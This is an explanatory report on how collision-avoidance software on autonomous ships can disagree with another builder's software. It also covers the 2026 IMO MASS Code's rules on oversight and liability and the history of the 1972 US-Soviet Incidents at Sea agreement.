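
If two ships disagree about whether one is overtaking the other, it can happen that neither keeps clear. Suppose one ship comes up on another from behind its starboard beam. If it is more than 22.5 degrees behind the beam, it is overtaking and must keep clear. If it is slightly further forward, the encounter is a crossing and the ship ahead must keep clear. When the angle is close to the line, a small error in either ship's estimate can cause both programs to give their own ship priority, so both ships hold their course. The regulations tell a crew in doubt to assume that it is overtaking, but a program can apply that rule only if its designer has specified how close to the line counts as doubt.

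Even closely related programs define overtaking differently. In two papers that share an author, Hanna Krasowski, Müller and colleagues count a ship as overtaking if it is faster than the other by any amount, while Krasowski and colleagues require it to be significantly faster.

Programs can also differ on whether there is a risk of collision. In the example with the slower ship B, the ships were expected to pass 0.51 miles apart. If A's designer set the limit for risk at half a mile and B's designer set it at one mile, A's program finds no risk and carries on across B's bow, while B's program holds its course and waits for A to turn.

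A similar problem arises when the two programs look different lengths of time ahead. With both ships at 12 knots, a program on A that looks 15 minutes ahead detects the risk at 21:05 and turns, relying on B to hold its course. A program on B with the 7-minute limit detects no encounter until 21:13, and until then it treats B as free to turn towards its next waypoint. As the earlier example showed, a 60-degree turn to port by B at 21:05 would cancel A's turn and make the collision happen sooner. Dietrich and colleagues found in simulation that doubling the look-ahead time for their model boats, from 10 to 20 seconds, moved the average evasive turn from 6.8 seconds after the start to 4.0 seconds.

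Jeong and colleagues try to deal with the uncertainty by having the ship act sooner. Their program, trained partly on recorded ship traffic, predicts on which side another ship will pass. If the prediction is unclear, the program favours a turn that will quickly make the passing side clear, even when its own ship is the stand-on vessel. This could prevent a near miss with a ship that ignores the rules, but it can also disrupt a turn already planned by a give-way vessel that follows them.

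### Planning jointly with the other boat

Model predictive control plans a short way ahead, carries out only the first step, and then plans again with fresh measurements. *Interaction-Aware Sampling-Based Motion Planning for Autonomous Surface Vessels in Urban Waterways* (Trevisan, Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues, October 2026) presents a version for canal boats. Ten times a second, each boat's program draws 1,000 possible sequences of thrust for its own boat and for the other boat, and simulates the next 10 seconds of each. It gives every joint plan a penalty and averages the sequences, with most weight on those with the lowest penalties. In the simulations, the penalty for a collision is 20 times the penalty for breaking a rule, so the program can break a rule when it finds no better plan.

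Trevisan and colleagues tested this on maps of Amsterdam canals, with 100 head-on and 100 crossing encounters for each planner. They counted rule breaches only in the runs that both boats completed.

| Planner | Head-on: completed | Head-on: breaches | Crossing: completed | Crossing: breaches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plans for both boats | 100 | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| Assumes the other boat holds its course | 92 | 48 | 98 | 11 |
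| Older model predictive controller | 52 | 4 | 74 | 38 |

In an earlier study of the same encounters, the older controller failed mostly because the boats got stuck. Its penalty for breaking rules acted like a force pushing the boats apart, so they could not get past each other in a narrow canal.

The second row is more relevant to strangers. Both boats ran the same program, but each predicted that the other would simply keep going. In a quarter of the head-on runs both turned left, although the rules require both to turn right. In most crossings the boat with priority slowed down, and the other crossed ahead of it. Identical software therefore does not ensure coordination if each copy predicts the other's behaviour wrongly.

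The boats in the first row coordinated because each copy of the software had a nearly correct model of the other. Trevisan and colleagues explicitly assume that every boat minimises the same cost function. With four boats, the joint planner completed all 180 runs with three rule breaches, while the version that expected the other boats to hold their course failed in 18 of 60 runs.

They then tried the joint planner outdoors, at a lake facility of Delft University of Technology. Two model boats, each 90 centimetres long and limited to 0.3 metres a second, met head-on ten times and on crossing courses ten times. There were no collisions or rule violations. Both boats ran the same planner, and they sent each other their positions and speeds by Wi-Fi, but not their goals or plans. The test shows that the method can run on a small onboard computer and cope with wind, waves and imperfect position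 estimates, but not how either boat would fare against one running another builder's software. Twenty encounters is also a small sample, since a planner that broke a rule in one encounter in ten would have a 12% chance of completing all twenty without a violation.

### Training on the hardest cases

In reinforcement learning, a program improves by trial and error in simulation, guided by a numerical reward. It learns only from the situations it meets, and random traffic produces few difficult ones. Müller and colleagues therefore use falsification, a deliberate search for cases in which the program breaks a rule. A search algorithm adjusts the other ship's movements to minimise the robustness score. The other ship must also obey the rules, so that any breach is the program's fault. The hard cases go into a pool that the program trains on, and the search continues as the program improves.

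They compared this with ordinary training on random encounters, using 10,000 simulated test cases of each kind. The falsification figures cover three search algorithms.

| | Ordinary training | Training with falsification |
|---|---|---|
| Random tests: obeyed the rule when it applied | 78% | 89–90% |
| Random tests: reached its goal | 75% | 44–47% |
| Hard tests: obeyed the rule when it applied | 36% | 72–73% |

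Training with falsification clearly improved compliance, but on ordinary voyages the programs made wider turns and reached their destination less than half the time. They also still broke the rule in more than a quarter of the hard cases where it applied, even though the other ship behaved correctly in all of them. Müller and colleagues suggest adding a separate safeguard that can replace an unsafe action. They tested only two ships at a time because the pairwise rules can conflict when more ships are involved.

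### Monitoring during the encounter

A runtime monitor checks the rules while the ship is moving and triggers an evasive turn when needed. Dietrich and colleagues built one that considers a range of positions the other vessel might occupy over the next 2.5 seconds, instead of a single predicted path. It triggers a turn if any of those positions would amount to an encounter. The team estimated the range from simulations, which they had adjusted using about 100 runs with physical model vessels.

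They tested the new monitor in a laboratory pool, on a one-metre model tug that met a 2.6-metre model drillship. Cameras supplied the positions. They compared three triggers over 40 encounters each, about half of them in waves. The rates they report work out to no missed encounters and no collisions for the new monitor, five of each for a temporal-logic monitor that used a single predicted path, and one of each for the usual trigger in maritime research, which is based on time to closest approach.

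These results are good evidence that a single predicted path is too optimistic. They are weaker evidence of an advantage over the usual trigger, because the difference is one collision in 40 encounters. The usual trigger also reacted sooner on average in head-on encounters, although Dietrich and colleagues found it inconsistent, with some turns too early and others too late.

The three approaches can work together. Model predictive control and a trained program both choose manoeuvres, but the trained program does most of its computing in advance and is harder to inspect. A monitor can be added to either. It could also check whether another ship is giving way as the rules require, which a stand-on vessel needs to know before it acts alone.

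### Extending the rules to three or more ships

In October 2026, Lercher, Mahesh and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable and Deployable Multi-Agent Motion Planning via Posetal Games from Legal Guidelines*, proposed a way to extend the pairwise rules to any number of ships. A posetal game is a game in which each player has several aims and ranks only some of them against each other. (The name comes from "poset", short for partially ordered set.)

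The method works in five steps:

1. For every pair of ships, the program scores collision avoidance, the duty to give way and the duty to stand on. Full compliance scores zero and worse breaches score lower.
2. A public guideline ranks avoiding collisions above both duties. It does not rank the two duties against each other, because the regulations do not.
3. Each ship has a list of possible paths. The program looks for combinations that are equilibria, as in the go-or-yield game, using each ship's own ranking in place of payoffs.
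4. Each ship may add private aims, such as arriving quickly, but only below its legal duties.
5. If several equilibria remain, a public score and a fixed tie-break select one.

Lercher and colleagues prove that private aims can remove equilibria but never add them. A shipowner's preferences therefore cannot turn an illegal combination of paths into an acceptable one. The same holds when a regulator adds a priority, for example by ranking the duty to give way above the duty to stand on. If the software instead uses a weighted sum of penalties, changing one weight can alter a ship's behaviour in ways that are hard to foresee.

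In one simulated encounter, three ships converge so that each must give way to one of the others and stand on for the other. The legal rules alone allow 102 equilibria, and adding the ships' private aims leaves 17. In the selected equilibrium, all three ships turn to starboard. Each breaks its duty to stand on, but the program can show that any path that kept this duty would have worsened the ship's breach of its duty to give way.

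In seven simulated encounters between two to four ships, the selected solutions had no collisions and 13 breaches of the lesser duties, all of which the program certified as "forced". "Forced" means only that the ship could not have reduced the breach without doing worse on something that the guideline ranks higher or does not rank against it. The guideline does not rank giving way against standing on, so a ship can fail to give way and still receive the certificate if giving way would have made it break a duty to stand on. A regulator who wanted to prevent this would have to add the missing priority.

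The method can also use public information alone to identify a ship that ignores the law. According to the abstract, it succeeded in all tested cases, but in the detailed results it succeeded in three out of four. In the fourth case, the ship that ignored the rules happened to have priority over both others, so it broke no rule by going straight ahead at full speed.

The main difficulty for ships that are strangers is that they must already share the same guideline, scoring and protocol for exchanging proposed paths. In the tests, each ship committed to its entire path before the encounter began. The protocol that always finds the best equilibrium took 159 messages in the three-ship case and required each ship to know the others' possible paths. A simpler protocol took about 11 messages and didn't require that knowledge, but it does not always find the best solution. The computation grows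 exponentially with the number of ships. For two ships, the existing regulations assign the roles without any messages.

### Tests with another builder's software

There is very little evidence about what happens when collision-avoidance programs from different builders meet. Krasowski and colleagues say that researchers usually either test one program against ships that sail in a straight line or repeat recorded tracks, or run the same algorithm on all the ships. Tests on real boats are rare because they are expensive.

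Some studies have tested programs against unfamiliar behaviour. Krasowski and colleagues tested their program among copies of itself and among ships that followed recorded or hand-made tracks. They reported no collisions when every ship ran a copy. Jeong and colleagues ran 2,400 simulations that included uncooperative ships, and also tried their program on a real boat at sea. In earlier work by some of Trevisan's colleagues, the canal planner stopped for a simulated human-piloted boat that ignored the rules, and continued once the boat had passed. However, a ship on a recorded track cannot respond to the program, and a scripted ship has no thresholds of its own that might conflict with the program's.

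Boats from two rival builders, Saronic and BlackSea Technologies, collided in a US Navy trial off California in July 2025. Reuters (2025), in *The US Navy is building a drone fleet to take on China. It's not going well*, reported that one uncrewed boat stalled. While officials were trying to fix a software fault, a second boat hit its starboard side, jumped over its deck and landed back in the water. Some weeks earlier, a BlackSea boat under tow suddenly accelerated and capsized the support boat, throwing its captain into the water.

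The collision is a warning about mixed fleets, but it is weak evidence about mismatched rules. The public account describes a breakdown followed by a failure to avoid a stationary boat, and does not suggest that two working programs classified an encounter differently. A boat's builder also may not have written the software that steers it, since the Navy was buying some control software separately. No published test seems to have run two independently written programs through a long series of crossings and counted how often they agreed on their roles.

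### The proposal for a road test

Woerner, Benjamin and colleagues (2019), in *Quantifying protocol evaluation for autonomous collision avoidance*, proposed a "road test" that vessels would take before operating around people. Drawing on court cases and experience at sea, they turned the main steering rules into numerical scores. A give-way vessel would lose marks for acting late or making a turn too small to notice, and a stand-on vessel for changing course or speed when it should not.

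The scoring is still a research tool. Lercher and colleagues, who include Michael Benjamin from the original team, list it as one possible source of scores for their own method. The road test does not seem to have become a standard examination. The international code for autonomous ships adopted in 2026 requires them to follow the collision regulations, but researchers still mostly write their own tests and choose their own pass marks. In 2025 Krasowski and colleagues wrote that there was no standard way to compare programs by simulating ships that react to each other.

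Besides catching bad software, a shared test would force builders to agree on what counts as a risk, a head-on meeting or an early turn, or at least to design for the examiner's definitions. That would remove many of the mismatches described above, even if the chosen numbers were somewhat arbitrary.

The same program could pass or fail depending on which encounters the test used and counted. The ordinary program trained by Müller and colleagues complied in 96% of random encounters, but that figure includes encounters in which the rule never applied. Where the rule did apply, the program complied in 78% of random encounters and only 36% of those found by a deliberate search for failures. Builders could also tune their software to a fixed list of encounters, so the test would need new cases, including some in which the other ship runs a competitor's program.

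## The law for ships without a crew on board

There is no standard test for a ship's software, so it is judged legally against the collision regulations themselves. Some of their 1972 wording seems to assume that people are on the bridge. Rule 5 requires a look-out "by sight and hearing", and Rule 2 refers to the "ordinary practice of seamen" and to neglect by a ship's owner, master or crew. A maritime autonomous surface ship (MASS) can operate to some degree without human control. If nobody is on board, it is not obvious that the ship can keep a look-out, show good seamanship or have a master.

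### Sight, hearing and seamanship

Margat and Stadermann report in *The Application of COLREGs by Autonomous and Unmanned Vessels* that legal writers generally accept sensors as a way of meeting Rule 5, which requires a lookout by sight and hearing. The regulations do not define sight or hearing, and crews already use radar and the automatic identification system to supplement their senses. Similarly, the overtaking rule depends on seeing another ship's stern light but does not require a human eye to see it.

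The writers disagree about whether the text has to change first. Some think that "sight and hearing" already covers cameras and microphones, while others want an amendment even if computer vision works well enough. Reinterpreting the text is quicker, but courts in different countries could reach different answers. An amendment would largely avoid that, but it needs wide agreement among governments. The safety committee of the International Maritime Organization (IMO) reviewed the question and concluded that ships making their own decisions would require amendments. The problems it listed included lights and sound signals, the role of the master and the responsibility of remote operators.

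Classification societies, the private bodies that set technical standards for ships and inspect them on behalf of governments, have also published demanding guidelines for sensors. DNV requires a view all around the ship and wants a remote operator to detect objects as well as a crew on the bridge would. Bureau Veritas expects sensors to pick out a person in the water several hundred metres away. Margat and Stadermann estimate that sending video sharp enough for a person watching from shore would take about 150 megabits a second, more than they think a satellite or medium-range radio link can carry. Software on board could analyse the images and send only its findings, but the person ashore would then depend on the software's interpretation of the scene.

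Good seamanship is harder to translate, because no text lists what it involves. One definition that Margat and Stadermann quote requires only the ability of an average good master and crew, so software would not have to match the best officers. But much of what average officers do comes from experience and unwritten habit. A program could learn those habits from records of good navigators, though its decisions would then be hard to trace.

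When classification societies mention seamanship in their guidelines on autonomous ships, they apply it to the people in remote control centres, not the software. That works if a person is steering from shore, but if the operator steps in only when there is danger, it is unclear who exercises seamanship for the rest of the voyage.

The United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea requires each ship to be in the charge of a qualified master and officers, but does not expressly require them to be on board. A master ashore with working controls is arguably in charge of the ship, but arguably stops being in charge if the radio link to the ship fails.

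### Which ships the MASS Code covers

In May 2026 governments adopted the IMO's *International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (MASS Code)* (2026), under which a ship's master can be ashore. The Code supplements the International Convention for the Safety of Life at Sea (SOLAS), the main treaty on merchant ship safety. It applies to cargo ships of 500 gross tonnage or more, according to the U.S. Coast Guard's *Adoption of the International Code* (2026). The resolution adopting it invites governments to apply it to smaller ships as far as practicable. The Code does not cover passenger ships, high-speed cargo craft or warships.

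A ship can come under the Code even with a full crew. The Code applies to individual functions, so a ship whose crew runs the engines while software steers would be covered for the steering. To make a ship a MASS, the technology has to take over or supplement work that the crew on board would otherwise do; better automation alone is not enough. Kei (2026), in *MASS Momentum*, says the industry is shifting its focus from fully unmanned ships to a range of supervised and remotely supported ones.

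### How a goal-based code treats collisions

The chapters on specific functions, such as navigation, are goal-based, meaning they set out what a system must achieve and let the designer choose how. Many older safety rules are prescriptive. DNV's *IMO MSC 111* (2026) reports that the committee also adopted a prescriptive rule at the same session, which requires guard rails on certain structures to have at least three courses. An inspector can check that rule by counting the courses, but the provisions on avoiding collisions have three levels, none of which includes a requirement that can be checked by counting.

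| Level | Provision on avoiding collisions |
|---|---|
| Goal | Provide for safe navigation |
| Functional requirement | The navigation system has a means of acting in accordance with the collision regulations |
| Expected performance | Changes of course or speed are timely and within safe operating limits; they rest on an assessment of the risk; they do not create another situation with an intolerable risk |

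The Code defines an intolerable risk as one that would "neither be negligible nor tolerable", and it gives programmers no distance, angle or time for a manoeuvre. The company seeking approval agrees the pass criteria with the flag state, the country where the ship is registered. Two flag states could therefore approve programs that differ on when a risk of collision begins, as with the half-mile and one-mile limits in the earlier example.

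Goal-based rules have an advantage in a field that is changing this fast, because a precise requirement for today's cameras might soon be out of date or exclude a better sensor. But the numbers that two strangers most need to share are about conduct, such as when a give-way vessel must turn, and these need not change with each new sensor. A regulator could specify them and still leave the choice of sensors open.

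### Certificates and the master ashore

A ship approved under the Code carries a MASS Safety Certificate. An attached record describes how the ship will operate, which tasks people and software perform, and which remote operations centres may control it. Each centre needs its own certificate for every ship it operates. Inspectors survey the ship at the start and at regular intervals, and may survey it again after a software update that could affect the system's stability. The certificate lapses if the ship moves to another country's register.

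Approval involves simulation and tests of components and the whole system. The Code does not specifically require testing against another builder's collision-avoidance software. A certificate is therefore evidence that the ship works within the limits its owner has described, but only indirect evidence of how it will behave when it meets a ship that runs different software.

Every ship must have a human master who is always responsible for it, whatever the software is doing. The master may work from a remote operations centre, but should be on board if anyone else is. Several people may serve as master during one voyage, but only one at a time. The people in charge must be able to override the navigation system immediately, using simple controls that are independent of it.

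In *A new International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships*, Friedman (2026), working from a late draft, sees a contradiction between autonomy and this requirement for human oversight, and doubts whether any function could be completely autonomous in practice. The adopted text partly avoids the contradiction by defining a system as autonomous if it can determine its actions without human intervention under specified conditions. A system can meet that definition while a person stands ready to intervene.

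The Code calls for remote operators to have "ample time" to understand the situation before they take over, which is difficult in practice. In the crossing described earlier, the ships close from 2.8 miles to 2.0 between 21:10 and 21:13. If an operator needs those three minutes to work out what is happening, the ships will have covered more than a quarter of the distance between them before the operator can act. The right to override is therefore of little use unless the software alerts the operator early.

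### The timetable

The Code is voluntary for now. The IMO's *New international framework will regulate ships* (2026) sets out the steps towards a mandatory version.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 1 July 2026 | The voluntary Code takes effect |
| December 2026 | A working group resumes, to plan an "experience-building phase" |
| 2028 | The IMO develops the mandatory Code and considers a new SOLAS chapter |
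| By 1 July 2030 | Expected adoption of the mandatory Code |
| 1 January 2032 | The mandatory Code enters into force |

The last two dates could slip. The IMO's *Report of the Maritime Safety Committee on its 111th Session* records that several delegations called them unrealistic and suggested 2036 for entry into force. The committee kept the dates but said it might have to revisit them. In May, the working group ran out of time to plan the experience-building phase, in which governments will report how the Code works in practice, so that task was moved to the committee's December session.

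The draft tasks for that session include a template for those reports. If the template covered ordinary encounters as well as accidents, the reports would provide a count of meetings that ended safely, which collision records lack. There may be few encounters to count at first. The IMO describes the number of crewless and remotely operated ships as limited, and the Japanese trials reported to the committee used four vessels.

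The Code is voluntary, but the collision regulations already bind ships with or without a crew. Until the Code becomes mandatory, countries may treat the same ship differently. In the committee's discussions, one government reiterated its right to regulate the entry of autonomous ships into its waters. Friedman points out that a ship whose sensors unintentionally gather information about a coastal state might lose its right of innocent passage, which lets a ship cross another country's territorial waters if it doesn't threaten that country's security.

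### Common rules, special rules or negotiation

The Code keeps one set of steering rules for all ships. It gives autonomous ships no privilege over conventional ones, so other crews do not have to keep clear of a ship merely because software is steering it. A small boat's crew therefore does not have to find out who or what is controlling each ship they meet. But software has to apply rules written for human judgement.

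Porathe considers whether the regulations need numbers, or whether a phrase such as "ordinary practice of seamen" is specific enough. Numbers would make programs easier to write and test, but a turn at three miles may be sensible in the open sea and impossible in a harbour. If the numbers went into the common rules, human crews would have to follow them too. Putting them in the approval standard for software would leave the crews' rules unchanged, but the numbers would have to produce manoeuvres that crews recognise as normal.

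Special steering rules would go further. The most cautious version would make an autonomous ship keep clear of every crewed one, much as the fast ferry's officers do by habit. This rule could fail badly if one ship misidentified the other. In the worked example, suppose ship B is autonomous and must therefore give way. If A's crew took B for an ordinary ship, each ship might turn to pass behind the other, and the two turns would again cancel out. Even if every crew could recognise an autonomous ship, some might learn to cut across its bow because they knew it would yield. Two autonomous ships that met would still need the ordinary rule.

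A third possibility is to let the ships' computers negotiate each encounter. This is most attractive when three or more ships meet and the rules for pairs of ships conflict. But every ship needs compatible equipment and a working link, and a yacht nearby may have neither. If two ships agreed to depart from the usual pattern, the yacht's crew would see them do it but could not tell why. Messages can also reach the wrong listener, as happened off Jebel Ali when the tanker's master misunderstood an instruction meant for a tug.

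Porathe proposes that automated ships signal to other ships that they are under automatic control and what they intend to do. This would not change which ship gives way. Under the Code, a ship may switch between autonomous and remote operation during a voyage, so it would need a signal that changes with the mode rather than a mark painted on the hull.

Such a signal would be most useful when something goes wrong. If an autonomous ship can no longer operate within its approved limits, for example because it has lost its link to shore, it enters a "fallback state", a response planned in advance. The Code requires the ship to be able to notify its own crew and remote operators, but that provision does not mention other ships nearby. Their crews would find it hard to predict the movements of a ship that slows or changes course for no visible reason. The existing signal for a vessel "not under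 command" is for ships that cannot keep out of the way, so it does not cover one that can still manoeuvre and is following a backup plan.

These considerations favour common rules as the default, with ships also displaying their mode and declaring their intentions. Negotiation makes sense where the rules for pairs of ships don't cover the situation, provided that a ship can fall back on the common rules if the ships don't agree in time.

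### What ships could send each other

Ships may soon have a better channel for declaring their intentions. In May 2026 the IMO's safety committee changed SOLAS to let ships carry the VHF Data Exchange System (VDES) instead of the current automatic identification system. VHF is the short-range radio band that ships already use. The change takes effect on 1 January 2028, and carrying VDES remains voluntary.

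DNV lists four components. One does the job of the present identification system, one carries short messages for particular applications, and two exchange data, one by VHF radio between ships or with the shore and the other by satellite. Together they can carry more than a ship's identity, position, course and speed. Plausible additions include the ship's operating mode, its planned route, a turn it is about to make and a warning that it has entered a fallback state. These need little capacity. At 12 bytes for each position and time, a route with ten waypoints would take up 120 bytes, while the video stream in Margat and Stadermann's estimate would need almost 19 million bytes per second.

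Besides having a channel for messages, ships must agree on what each message means and when to send it. Work on this has begun for routes. Lloyd's Register's *NCSR 13 Summary Report* notes that an IMO sub-committee has finalised draft guidance on exchanging them, which the safety committee is expected to approve in December 2026.

In the crossing example, ship A could announce at 21:03 that it will turn 60 degrees to starboard at 21:05. The officer on B would know about the turn two minutes before A's lights changed, and could warn a third ship to expect it. The officer would still need to check that A turned. The new system adds authentication, which the IMO expects to reduce spoofing (false signals that imitate a real ship). Authentication can show that a message came from A, but not that A's software will carry out the plan or that the plan is lawful.

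Some ships will not have the new system, so other ships cannot assume that a ship that sends no message does not intend to turn. A declared plan should not give a ship priority either, because each ship would then have a reason to be the first to announce that it was going straight ahead.

### Who answers for a decision made by software

The Code lets software take over tasks but not responsibility for them. The master remains responsible for the ship's safe operation even when software chose the manoeuvre. The company operating the ship must manage the risks of automation, and those who develop, deploy or operate software should be able to account for its performance.

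These provisions do not settle who pays after a collision. If an autonomous ship misreads a crossing, fails to give way and hits a crewed ship, a court could divide the blame as the judge did in the *Ever Smart* case, by asking what competent crews would have done. The autonomous ship's owner would then be liable because a competent crew would have given way, and the other owner would not need to prove that a programmer had been careless. The autonomous ship's owner might later recover some of the money from the software's developer, depending on their contract.

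A court could instead ask whether the owner had taken reasonable care in choosing, maintaining and supervising the software. An owner with a valid certificate and an attentive remote operator might pass that test even though the ship broke the rules. The victim would then have to seek compensation from the developer or bear the loss.

Strict liability, which makes a party pay without proof of fault, would close that gap. During the committee's discussions, one government wanted the Code's preamble to emphasise liability, including possible strict liability for ships with more autonomy, but the adopted preamble does not mention liability. Strict liability would give owners a strong reason to buy reliable software and spare victims a technical dispute about how it works. But if it replaced the division of blame altogether, the owner of an autonomous ship would pay even when the other ship's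 crew caused the collision. It might also discourage owners from using software that was safer than the crew it replaced.

Blaming the master personally is different from making an owner pay. A master ashore who ignored an alarm has clearly failed in a duty, but one who received it 30 seconds before impact may have had no useful choice, and punishing that person would do little to prevent the next collision. Investigators would need to know what the software detected, when it raised the alarm and who was in command at that moment.

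Under the Code, the ship's systems should log enough detail to reconstruct its operation, including automated decisions, and investigators can request the data. The data only has to be stored for 30 days, so investigators have to secure it quickly. By comparison, the courts took seven years to settle how to divide the blame for the collision off Jebel Ali.

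## The 1972 agreement between the American and Soviet navies

The collision regulations were written for crews that want to pass each other safely. In the 1960s, American and Soviet captains often came close on purpose, to gather intelligence, disrupt an exercise or make the other side turn away first. A crew could do much of this without breaking a steering rule, because the regulations set no minimum distance and do not cover guns. In May 1972 the two governments signed the Agreement on the Prevention of Incidents On and Over the High Seas (INCSEA). It committed both navies to the collision regulations, added rules for conduct between rivals, and created a procedure for complaints.

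### Collisions and close passes before the talks

The dangerous encounters began in the air. McKinney (2019), in *Book Reviews*, summarises a history of them by the naval historian David Winkler. In the 1950s American aircraft flew near Soviet territory, and sometimes into it, to find radars, and more than a hundred airmen died in the confrontations. Satellites later took over much of this work, but the confrontations continued at sea. The Soviet Union sent out intelligence ships disguised as trawlers, which manoeuvred aggressively around American warships and sometimes collided with them. These ships were unarmed, so a collision was unlikely to start a battle. By the late 1960s the Soviet navy had enough warships to use them in the same way.

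In May 1967 the American destroyer USS *Walker* collided with Soviet warships in the Sea of Japan while trying to keep them from disrupting flights from the aircraft carrier USS *Hornet*. Pedrozo (2012), in *The U.S.-China Incidents at Sea Agreement*, dates the collisions to May 1968, but McKinney places the Sea of Japan clashes in 1967. The earlier date also fits better with the United States' proposal for talks in March 1968, which came after several collisions.

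On 25 May 1968 a Soviet Tu-16 bomber made several close passes of the carrier USS *Essex* in the Norwegian Sea, then crashed while attempting another, killing the whole crew. Pedrozo counts the crash among the events that led to the agreement. It may have helped to persuade the Soviet government, but it cannot have prompted the American proposal, which was already two months old. A commander in Moscow who heard only that a bomber had disappeared beside an American carrier could easily have concluded that the Americans had shot it down.

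### Four years from proposal to signature

The Federation of American Scientists dates the Soviet acceptance to November 1970. The delegations met in Moscow in October 1971 and in Washington in May 1972. According to Smith, in *Incidents‐at‐Sea Treaty, U.S.–Soviet*, they needed only two nine-day sessions because naval staffs kept the talks practical and away from political attention. The Soviet side apparently had its own reason to want a deal, as McKinney reports a real fear in Moscow that young, inexperienced officers might rashly start a confrontation between the superpowers.

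The first round produced a provisional text that met all the major American objectives. According to Sonnenfeldt's White House memo, *NSSM on US-Soviet Incidents at Sea Talks* (1971), and the papers attached to it, this was partly because the Soviet delegation had agreed to postpone the subject of encounters between aircraft. The American negotiator, John Warner, had no authority to discuss that subject, and he expected Moscow to withhold final approval until a second round dealt with it. Sonnenfeldt supported further talks but wanted a study first, so that the American position would protect the country's "operational and intelligence interests".

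The United States intended to keep watching the Soviet fleet at close range, and Soviet intelligence ships were doing the same to the American fleet. The two sides therefore negotiated how to conduct surveillance safely rather than whether to stop it. Warner, by then Secretary of the Navy, and Admiral Sergei Gorshkov signed the agreement in Moscow on 25 May 1972, during President Nixon's summit there.

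### What the articles require

*Avoiding and Managing Hazardous Incidents in the Euro-Atlantic Area* (Pedrozo and Raynova, 2016) summarises the provisions. The table leaves out Articles I and VIII, which deal with definitions and duration.

| Article | Main duties |
|---|---|
| II | Captains strictly observe the international collision rules |
| III (ships) | Stay well clear of the other navy's ships, unless the collision rules require holding course and speed |
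| | Do not hinder its formations, or ships that are handling aircraft or taking on supplies |
| | Do not manoeuvre in formation through recognised traffic lanes |
| | Keep surveillance ships at a distance that avoids any risk of collision |
| | Use agreed signals, including one for submarines exercising nearby |
| | Do not simulate attacks, launch objects towards passing ships or light up their bridges |
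| IV (aircraft) | Approach ships and aircraft with great caution; no simulated attacks, aerobatics over ships or hazardous objects dropped near them |
| V | Signal before launching or landing aircraft; aircraft show lights in the dark |
| VI | Broadcast a warning, as a rule three to five days ahead, of anything that will endanger ships or aircraft |
| VII | Exchange information on collisions and other incidents through naval attachés |
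| IX | Meet within a year, and then annually, to review how the agreement is working |
| X | Set up a committee to study fixed minimum distances |

A simulated attack means aiming guns, missile launchers or torpedo tubes at the other side, whose crew cannot tell it from a real attack until a weapon fires. If both navies stop aiming at each other in peacetime, captains no longer have to guess whether an aimed gun is part of a simulation, and real preparations for an attack become easier to recognise.

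Suppose an American carrier group plans to fire missiles on a Friday. It broadcasts a warning on Monday so that Soviet ships and aircraft know which area to avoid. A Soviet intelligence ship comes to watch anyway, as the agreement allows. When the carrier signals that it is about to launch aircraft, the intelligence ship has to leave the carrier room to hold a steady course. If the intelligence ship cuts across the carrier's bow, the American crew records and reports it. The US Navy passes the complaint to the Soviet naval attaché in Washington, and the two navies can discuss it at their next annual meeting. A Soviet complaint would go through the American attaché in Moscow.

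When the agreement was signed in Moscow in May 1972, the collision rules in force were the 1960 edition, which had taken effect in September 1965. Raynova and Pedrozo both identify the collision rules in the agreement with the 1972 regulations, but according to the U.S. Naval Institute's *New Rules of the Road*, delegates from 46 countries met to revise the rules from 4 to 20 October 1972, more than four months after the signing. Pedrozo argues that INCSEA bound the two navies to respect the 1972 regulations before they became law, but governments had not yet adopted them when it was signed. The two fleets later moved to the new edition, as other ships did.

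The first annual review led to a protocol, signed in Washington on 22 May 1973, in which each side promised not to simulate attacks on the other's non-military ships, such as freighters and fishing boats. The protocol does not give those ships' crews the duties of a warship, so some accounts overstate it when they describe it as extending the whole agreement to merchant ships.

### The dispute over fixed distances

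The Soviet side wanted the agreement to specify how close ships and aircraft could come to each other, but the US Navy insisted on general rules of conduct. Moss, in the U.S. Naval Institute's *Revisit Incidents at Sea*, writes that a deal was possible only because the Soviet negotiators gave way, on the promise that the two sides could return to the question. They could do so in the committee provided for in Article X, but 45 years later they still had not settled the question. In 2016 the Russian admiral Vladimir Komoyedov was still complaining that the agreement set no minimum distance.

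As with numerical rules for autonomous ships, no single minimum distance between ships would suit every situation. A captain could keep the required distance and still obstruct the other ship. A large minimum distance would also have prevented the navies from watching each other closely, which both wanted to keep doing.

Moss thinks it may be time to set fixed distances for encounters with aircraft. In February 2017 a Russian Su-24 flew within 200 yards of the destroyer USS *Porter* in the Black Sea, at more than 500 knots. An aircraft at that speed covers 200 yards in about seven-tenths of a second. American rules of engagement require a captain to defend the ship against demonstrated hostile intent, and a general duty of "caution" does little to help the captain judge intent that quickly. With a limit of one nautical mile, both sides would know in advance that a closer pass was a violation,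 and radar could prove it. The captain would still have little time to react, because the aircraft would cross that distance in about seven seconds.

### Complaints and the annual review

Vice Admiral John Weinel led the American delegation at the first review, in May 1973. According to *Trust Began with a Lie* (Winkler, 2016), Weinel ordered the delegates not to boast, not to look for secrets, and to admit to themselves that the Russians might be right. The Soviet delegation's luggage had gone missing on the way to Washington. When Admiral Vladimir Alekseyev demanded to know where it was, Weinel answered that the Americans had not finished searching it. This was untrue, but Alekseyev went around Washington praising Weinel's honesty. The story suggests that personal rapport helped, though the procedure did not depend on the two men's rapport, since later delegations kept using it without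 them.

The agreement faced a harder test in spring 1980, a few months after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. The United States had sent a landing ship, USS *Harlan County*, to observe Soviet anti-submarine exercises in the Barents Sea. Winkler (2022), in *We Are Not Hearing About Any Fiftieth Anniversary IncSea Celebrations*, reports that American officials alleged that Soviet ships and aircraft committed six violations between 11 and 18 April, and protested to the Soviet attaché. Two more incidents followed, on 20 and 26 April.

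The next review was due in Moscow on 12 May. Admiral Thomas Hayward, the head of the US Navy, considered postponing it, and another admiral asked the Defense Department to approve a 90-day delay if Hayward wanted one. M. J. Cifrino, a legal adviser, argued against a delay because the Soviet government might claim that the United States had broken the agreement and that the two sides had to renegotiate it. Cifrino also argued that the review was the means of seeking redress for violations, so cancelling it because of violations would defeat its purpose. Cifrino prevailed, and the delegation went to Moscow and raised the *Harlan County* incidents.

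The Americans showed their disapproval of the invasion of Afghanistan by declining the lavish entertainment outside the capital. The Soviet officers were rather hurt and kept pointing out that their navy had not taken part. Reviews over the next three years were plain but cordial.

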